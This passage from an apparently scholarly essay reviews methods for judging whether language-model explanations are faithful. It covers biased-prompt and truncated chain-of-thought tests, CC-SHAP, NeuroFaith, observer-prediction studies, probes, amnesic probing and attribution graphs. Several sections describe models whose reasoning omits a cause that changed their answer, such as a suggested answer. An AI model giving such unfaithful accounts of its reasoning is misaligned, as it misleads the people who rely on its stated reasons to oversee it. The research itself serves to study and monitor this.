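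Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an inserted word may act indirectly. Adding "blue" could make the model rely more on "tall", and then an explanation that mentions only height might be right. They think this is rare but did not test it. They checked 800 explanations by hand for paraphrases of the inserted words, which the automatic check would have missed, and found none.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

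A large language model's chain of thought looks like explain-then-predict, but the model can still use the question when it generates the answer. The reasoning may therefore determine the answer, contribute to it or have no effect.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought by adding a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the bias changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the bias. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the test in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) with a question that asks whether 3! equals 3 or 6. After a user suggests 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers 3.

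In this example, the answer follows from the written steps, but the suggestion influenced those steps without appearing in them, much as a discarded word can influence a rationale. Parcalabescu and Frank object that it is unclear whether a model recognises the bias, and that nobody should expect it to report a feature it does not recognise. This objection concerns honesty more than faithfulness, because if the suggestion caused the answer, the reasoning omits a cause whether or not the model could have reported it.

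In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested the other path, from the reasoning to the answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If a model writes that 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 after such a change and still answers 6, the answer did not depend on that step. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the reasoning improved accuracy only marginally in these experiments. A model that could answer without the steps had little need to follow them, so the results may not be informative about harder problems.

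In 2025, Chua and Evans, and separately Chen and colleagues, gave hidden cues to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, and checked whether the models mentioned the cues. The same year, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for errors in models' reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both approaches become less informative as models improve, because stronger models follow misleading cues less often and make fewer such errors. If a model ignores a cue, there is no influence for its explanation to disclose or omit. Anthropic stated in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

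### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank make a more general objection to the tests by Atanasova, Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues. These tests compare a model's outputs under different inputs without examining the computation that produced the answer, so they measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another. A model could pass even if it produced its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another.

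To see how much the tests agree, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that each test counted as faithful for three of the models.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biased prompt | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
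| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistakes in the reasoning | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Reworded reasoning | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The results for GPT-2 explain part of the disagreement. This older and weaker model rarely changed its answer when the prompt or the reasoning changed. Tests that add a bias to the prompt count an unchanged answer as faithful, while tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning count it as unfaithful. GPT-2 therefore scored either 100% or 0% on the chain-of-thought tests for the same behaviour.

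Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which does not edit the input. It uses Shapley values, the quantities that Kernel SHAP estimates, to calculate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. For each output token, it divides the contributions φ by their total size:

*r*(*j*) = φ(*j*) / Σᵢ |φ(*i*)|

It averages these ratios over the answer's tokens and, separately, over the explanation's tokens, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the input words contributed in the same proportions to both. If "best", "unpredictable" and "comedy" contributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a positive label but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score would be about 0.31, because "comedy" dominated the explanation but hardly affected the label.

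Most scores in the experiments were close to zero. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer scored −0.11, and those of the chat version scored 0.13. Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions as necessary for faithfulness, which is debatable because an explanation must be grammatical, and some input words may affect its wording but not the answer. They describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, but one that comes closer to the model's internal workings than the other measures do.

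Their argument weakens the case for trusting an explanation that passes a test more than it weakens the case for distrusting one that fails. If adding a suggested answer to a prompt changes a model's choice and the explanation doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the network.

### Comparing explanations with internal states

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) address the objection in *NeuroFaith* by comparing what an explanation mentions with what they can find inside the model. They study only predict-then-explain, where the explanation cannot have affected the answer but may still correctly describe how the model reached it.

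One of their tasks uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. A model can answer "Sweden" by first identifying Ingmar Bergman and then his country. A second language model extracts the intermediate person's name from the explanation. The researchers then use Patchscopes, a method that turns hidden states into text, to check whether the same name appears in the relevant hidden states during the prediction. If it does, they count the explanation as faithful.

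By this measure, explanations of correct answers were faithful in 68.8% of cases for Gemma 2 27B, the largest model tested, and in 48.4% for the 2B version. Across the models, the researchers found the true intermediate name in the internal states for only 48–65% of correct answers. Where they didn't find it, the model may have learned a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden, in which case an explanation that cites Bergman would be factually correct but unfaithful. Patchscopes may also have failed to decode a name that was there. Even when the name is found, the model may not have used it, which is a familiar problem with probes.

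For classification, the researchers use an intervention instead. They represent a concept such as "business" as a direction **c** in the model's internal states **h**, and subtract increasing amounts of it:

**h** ← **h** − λ**c**, with λ between 0 and 1

If the probability of the predicted label changes systematically with λ, the concept affected the prediction. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that pass this check. On a dataset of news articles, explanations of correct predictions scored 54.6% for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B model, so larger models' explanations were not always more faithful.

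This score penalises an explanation for citing concepts that had no effect, but not for omitting ones that did, so an explanation that named only one minor influence would score 100%. The inserted-word test instead checks whether an explanation omits a cause, and accepts any additional reasons. Because an explanation could pass either test and fail the other, using both would cover more of what users expect.

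Bhan and colleagues used edited models similar to those of Zaman and Srivastava to compare NeuroFaith with two older kinds of measure. NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings, so looking inside the model seems to help. But the method requires access to internal states and a good idea of which states and concepts to examine.

### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, and leave aside the model's internal process. If a model decides that a patient has heart disease and cites his age, an observer who reads this should be better at predicting the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

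They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and most pairs differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers, and four of these were also among the 18. Each predicted the tested model's second answer from its first answer, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

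gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.1%. This was 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a gain of about 35%. Every model had a positive average gain, from 11% for the smallest to 37%.

Part of this gain is not evidence that the explanations describe the models' own reasons. Without explanations, the observers expected the answer to change too often. One observer wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the tested model kept its answer, and explanations reduced this error rate to 18.2%. A plausible explanation from any source might have a similar effect.

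To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the average gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, a model's own explanations added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the substitutes did. This advantage was statistically significant for every family, and they take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, although most of the gain did not depend on that access.

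There were also serious failures that don't show up in the averages. Between 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Across the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers less accurate than they were without any explanation.

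This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the order of explanation and answer, because the researchers varied that order at random. A comparison using the Qwen 3 models is more directly relevant to reasoning traces. The researchers gave observers either the explanation written for the user or the full chain of thought, and the explanations helped more for every model in the family. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the traces. Also, only the explanations were written in response to a request to name the important factors. A trace may be less useful for predicting the model's next answer even if it contains more of what led to the current one.

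## Does the local versus global distinction hold?

Søgaard rejects the distinction between post-hoc and self-explaining methods but keeps the one between local and global methods, which he considers useful and largely agreed upon. Authors agree on the two terms but use them to answer three different questions.

Danilevsky and colleagues call an explanation local if it explains one prediction, and global if it explains how the model predicts independently of any particular input. Søgaard calls a method global if it fits something to a sample of texts. For Lyu and colleagues, a local explanation covers a single data point and its close neighbours, and a global one covers the entire data distribution.

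These questions can have different answers for one method. Suppose an influence function finds the training sentences that most influenced the 0.91 for the comedy sentence. The explanation's subject is local because it explains one prediction. Its data are global because the calculation uses second derivatives over the whole training set and scores every training sentence. Its reach is local because the ranking may be quite different for the next review.

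Surveys that classify explanations by subject can still set different standards for calling one global. Guidotti and colleagues require a global explanation to make the model's entire logic understandable. Madsen and colleagues require only that it summarize one aspect of the whole model, such as how the model relates words to each other, and they doubt that anyone could reduce a large neural network to a simple set of rules. None of the methods they list as global would meet Guidotti and colleagues' standard.

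### Where the surveys disagree

Madsen and colleagues classify mainly by subject and Søgaard by data, so they disagree about several methods.

| Method | What the result describes | Data it needs | Madsen and colleagues | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | The words that matter most across a dataset | LIME explanations for the whole dataset | Global | Local |
| Concept activation vectors | How a concept affects predictions | Labelled examples of the concept | Not listed | Global |
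| Influence functions | One prediction | The training set | Local | Local |
| TracIn | One prediction | Training examples and saved copies of the model | Local | Global |
| Challenge sets | Behaviour on a chosen kind of sentence | Sentences of that kind | Global | Local |
| Probes | Information in internal states | Labelled sentences | Global | Global |

Søgaard doesn't name SP-LIME. Its entry follows from his view that a local method stays local when somebody adds up its results.

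### Local explanations added together

People often want to know whether a local explanation reveals something general. Lyu and colleagues raise this question about methods that alter an input, because a problem found this way could concern one example or be much more widespread. One attempt at an answer is SP-LIME, which selects a few LIME explanations to represent a whole dataset.

SP-LIME's summary can hide differences in how a word affects predictions, because it adds up absolute weights and treats a word as the same feature wherever it occurs. Suppose "unpredictable" has a LIME weight of +0.4 in a review of a comedy and −0.4 in a review of a thriller with a muddled plot. The absolute weights add up to 0.8. Once SP-LIME has selected the first review, it counts the word as covered and gives the second no extra value for containing it, so the user may never learn that the word can also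 count against a film. Even if both LIME explanations were accurate, the selection would still give a misleading picture of the model.

Madsen and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate the selection algorithm as well as the local explanations. In the experiment described earlier, most people chose the better classifier even when the explanations they saw were picked at random. They could evidently draw a correct general conclusion from a few local explanations, at least when one of the two classifiers was trained on biased data.

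Søgaard sees little benefit in calling a method global just because someone can combine its results. His usage keeps the method's label stable, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the combined results cover. For that reader, the size and variety of the dataset matter more than the fact that LIME explains one sentence at a time.

### Concepts fitted on a sample

Concept activation vectors work in the opposite direction, from a sample to single inputs. A researcher who wants to study the concept "humour" in the film-review classifier collects sentences that express it and others that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the internal states of the two groups, and the direction that separates them is the vector **v**. For a new sentence *x* with internal state **h**(*x*), the sensitivity of the positive score *f* to humour is

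S(*x*) = ∇*f*(**h**(*x*)) · **v**

If S is above zero for the comedy sentence, moving the internal state slightly towards "humour" would raise the classifier's score for the positive label. The researcher can also calculate S for 100 reviews that the classifier labels positive. If S is above zero for 80 of them, the concept's score for that label is 0.8. This is an example of what Madsen and colleagues call a class explanation.

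A single vector can therefore be used to explain one sentence or a whole class. Søgaard uses this case to argue against Danilevsky and colleagues' definition, because the function that produces the explanations is global but its output depends on the input. He classifies the method as global because the vector comes from a sample and is only as good as that sample. But he also claims that global methods cannot be applied locally, even though he describes this one as mapping individual examples to local explanations.

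Classifying by data does draw attention to a possible error in the explanation. If all the humorous examples came from long reviews, **v** might represent length as much as humour. The result for the comedy sentence would then be wrong because of examples the user never sees. A user who knew only that the explanation concerned one prediction would have no reason to check those examples.

### Training examples

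TracIn and influence functions answer the same question about a prediction: which training examples affected it. TracIn follows the model through its training. In the ideal version, researchers would record how much the error on the comedy sentence *x* fell each time the model trained on a given sentence *z*, and add up the changes. The practical version estimates this from the model's checkpoints:

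TracIn(*z*, *x*) = (1/*b*) Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(*x*) · ∇Lₜ(*z*)

Here *b* is the number of examples the model processes in one training step, ηₜ is the step size at checkpoint *t*, and the gradients are of the model's error on each sentence. With *b* = 1, a step size of 0.1 and gradient products of 3 and 1 at two checkpoints, the score is 0.4. A positive score means that training on *z* tended to reduce the error on *x*.

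Madsen and colleagues call both influence functions and TracIn local because each starts from one prediction. Søgaard calls influence functions local but TracIn global. The TracIn label is hard to reconcile with his definition, since TracIn fits no new parameters and only multiplies gradients from an already trained model. If the model's own training counted as fitting, every explanation of a trained model would be global. Søgaard also writes, when criticizing another taxonomy, that all explanations in terms of training examples are "necessarily local", which would include TracIn.

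Researchers have mostly validated these methods across many examples rather than on single predictions. Madsen and colleagues report that Han and colleagues removed the most influential 10% of training examples, retrained BERT and measured its performance on the test data. Performance was significantly lower than when they removed the least influential 10% or a random 10%. Another common test mislabels some training examples and checks whether the method finds them. TracIn did better than influence functions on this test, but with images. The test measures each example's influence on itself, whereas a user who asks about the comedy sentence needs to know its influence on a different example. Finding mislabeled examples is therefore only indirect evidence that a method's explanation of one prediction is right.

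### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of test sentences that researchers write to test for a suspected weakness in a model. HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether natural language inference models rely on shortcuts, such as predicting that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on shared words would predict that it does.

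Madsen and colleagues report that BERT was 17% accurate on examples like this, where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. It was 5% accurate when the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise, and 17% accurate when the hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise. On MultiNLI, the general dataset it was trained on, BERT was 83% accurate. Madsen and colleagues point out that an average over HANS would only measure robustness. The separate scores provide an explanation because they show which patterns mislead the model.

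They call this explanation global because it summarises the model. Søgaard calls challenge sets local because their sentences need not be representative of anything. Both labels partly fit HANS, because its results apply to many sentences, but only to those with one of the three patterns, and they don't show how often such sentences occur in ordinary use.

Lyu and colleagues leave challenge sets out of their survey because they class them, along with probes, as work on what a model knows rather than why it makes its predictions. This reason is unrelated to scope. It seems a little harsh for HANS, since a model that says "entailment" for almost every misleading pair of one kind, and does well elsewhere, probably responds to the shared words. However, the scores do not show how the network detects them.

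### What a probe leaves out

The label "global" is most likely to mislead when applied to probes. The surveys disagree about whether probes explain predictions at all. Madsen and colleagues include them among global explanations, under the question "What linguistic information does the model use". Danilevsky and colleagues exclude work on general model behaviour, which rules out most probes. Lyu and colleagues exclude probes because a model may encode information that it never uses.

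Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the components of a probing experiment in notation that makes this gap easy to see. The original model and the probe have different tasks:

original model *f*: *x* → *y*

probe *g*: *f*ₗ(*x*) → *z*

The model turns a sentence *x* into a prediction *y*, such as "positive". The probe takes the model's internal state at layer *l* and predicts a property *z*, such as the tense of the verb. High accuracy shows that *z* can be recovered from the state. The probe's task does not use *y*, so accuracy alone cannot show whether tense affected *y*.

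Much of the earlier criticism of probes concerned a different problem, that a powerful enough probe might learn the property by itself. Researchers responded with control tasks, in which words receive random labels, and with measures of how complex a probe must be to succeed. These checks can show that the information is easy to extract from the model, but not that the model uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this directly by training models on data where a property could not help. From MultiNLI they selected pairs whose premise and hypothesis both had past-tense main verbs, which left 69,652 training pairs. Because tense was the same for every label, a model could not use it to tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes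 to recover tense from both models' sentence representations, using separate sentences in different tenses. They repeated the procedure with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

The table shows the probes' accuracy for one of their models, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its internal states. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained embeddings: mixed data | Pre-trained embeddings: one value only | Random embeddings: mixed data | Random embeddings: one value only |
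|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% | 63.89% | 63.77% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. A researcher who saw only the 82.79% might have concluded that the model relied on tense to judge entailment, even though its training data had made tense useless for that. The kind of embedding mattered more. With random embeddings, the probes lost more than half of their advantage over guessing for tense, and somewhat less than half for the other two properties. Much of what the probes detected therefore seems to have come from word embeddings trained earlier on other text rather than from learning the task.

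Probes still scored above 50% with random embeddings, so Ravichander and colleagues looked for incidental encoding in an artificial task. The premise and the hypothesis were strings of letters, and the premise "entailed" the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probes did worse when the network's internal representation was smaller, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may encode information irrelevant to its task.

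Ravichander and colleagues tested recurrent networks and a simpler model that adds up word embeddings, leaving transformers to later work. Their figures are therefore limited evidence about current models, but one counterexample is enough to refute the inference that a model uses whatever information it encodes.

### Removing the property

The best reply on behalf of probes is that researchers can go on to intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property that a probe has found and check whether the model's predictions get worse. They first train a linear probe with weights W to predict, say, part of speech from BERT's internal states. They then project the states with a matrix P chosen so that

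W P **h** = 0

After the projection, this probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still detect it along another direction, so they repeat the procedure until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they pass the altered states to the part of BERT that outputs words.

Any such change might do damage, whatever information it removes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random as a control. The table shows the results at BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT output the right word about 94% of the time.

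| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
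| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Removing information about coarse parts of speech harmed those predictions far more than removing the same number of random directions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and that property's importance for predicting words.

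The researchers conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but the evidence is weak. To remove these relations, they removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states, which destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm. In a second experiment, where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. By their own rule, an equal drop is no evidence that the model uses the property.

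The second experiment also qualifies the result for phrases. In the first, BERT could see the word it had to output, which is easier than the task it was trained for. With the word hidden, removing the information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal, so BERT may have used that information slightly. Removing information about coarse parts of speech had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random removal.

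Even this well-supported result averages over very different cases. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, its accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The global statement "BERT uses part of speech" is therefore true but describes the model's predictions of nouns rather badly.

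Interventions can therefore turn a probe's finding into a causal claim, but a limited one. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and the directions it removes may also carry related properties. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech but not for grammatical relations. They advise caution about causal interpretations.

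When removing information has no effect, the result is also ambiguous. After part-of-speech information was removed from an earlier layer, later layers could often recover much of it. Phrase boundaries may also have mattered earlier in the network but become unnecessary by the last layer. Lyu and colleagues describe another problem with all such methods, called hindsight bias. If a model still gives the right answer when most of a document is hidden, it may still have used the hidden part when it was visible.

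### Probes and decision trees

Danilevsky and colleagues' standard example of a global self-explaining model is a decision tree. A probe is also labelled "global", and both describe the model without reference to a particular prediction. But reading a tree does give the reasons for its predictions. Lyu and colleagues' preprint gives the example of a node that tests whether the word "advertisement" appears more than twice. Suppose a spam filter starts with this test, labels an email as spam if the answer is yes, and otherwise tests for the word "meeting".

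The first test labels an email that contains "advertisement" three times as spam, so the filter never checks it for "meeting". If the sender deletes one "advertisement", the email goes to the second test. A reader can work this out from the tree, without an experiment, because the tests are the program that produces the label. A probe that recovered from a neural spam filter the number of times "advertisement" appears would support none of these conclusions.

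The difference between encoded and used information is thus independent of scope. A researcher could run a trained probe on the comedy sentence alone and report that the state for "unpredictable" identifies it as an adjective. That finding would be local, but it wouldn't explain the 0.91. This is probably why Luo and colleagues could treat probing as local while others call it global. For someone who wants reasons for predictions, scope matters less than whether the method has connected the information to the output, either by reading the actual computation, as with a tree, or by intervening in it.

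### Circuits and attribution graphs

Recent work on the internal mechanisms of language models makes the three questions even harder to answer with one word. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers usually look for a circuit by using a family of similar prompts. The result covers more than one prediction but much less than the whole model, which makes it similar to the class explanations of Madsen and colleagues.

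An attribution graph explains a single output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a replacement for some of the model's layers on a large sample of text. The replacement imitates those layers using features, which are internal units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to others and to the output. In one of their examples, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph connects features for Dallas to features for Texas, and these to the answer "Austin".

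This explanation is as local as a heat map in its subject, but it is global by Søgaard's criterion because the features come from training on a sample. Its reach is mixed, since the features for Texas may be active in many other prompts but the connections in the graph hold only for this one. The connections are limited in this way because the method fixes the model's attention weights at their values for this prompt.

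Atakishiyev and colleagues use "global" and "mechanistic" as synonyms, but a mechanistic explanation can be local. An attribution graph, for example, is mechanistic but explains only one output. Their own formula for a mechanistic explanation allows for this, because it doesn't require the internal functions to combine in the same way for every input.

The scope label also omits the main reasons to doubt such a graph. The replacement is a kind of surrogate model, so it may reach the same result as the original layers by other means. It also fails to reproduce part of their output, and the graph can include that part only as unexplained error. The researchers therefore test their graphs by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step mattered for that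 prompt. Researchers would have to test other prompts to find out whether the model takes the same step for other cities or when the question is worded differently.
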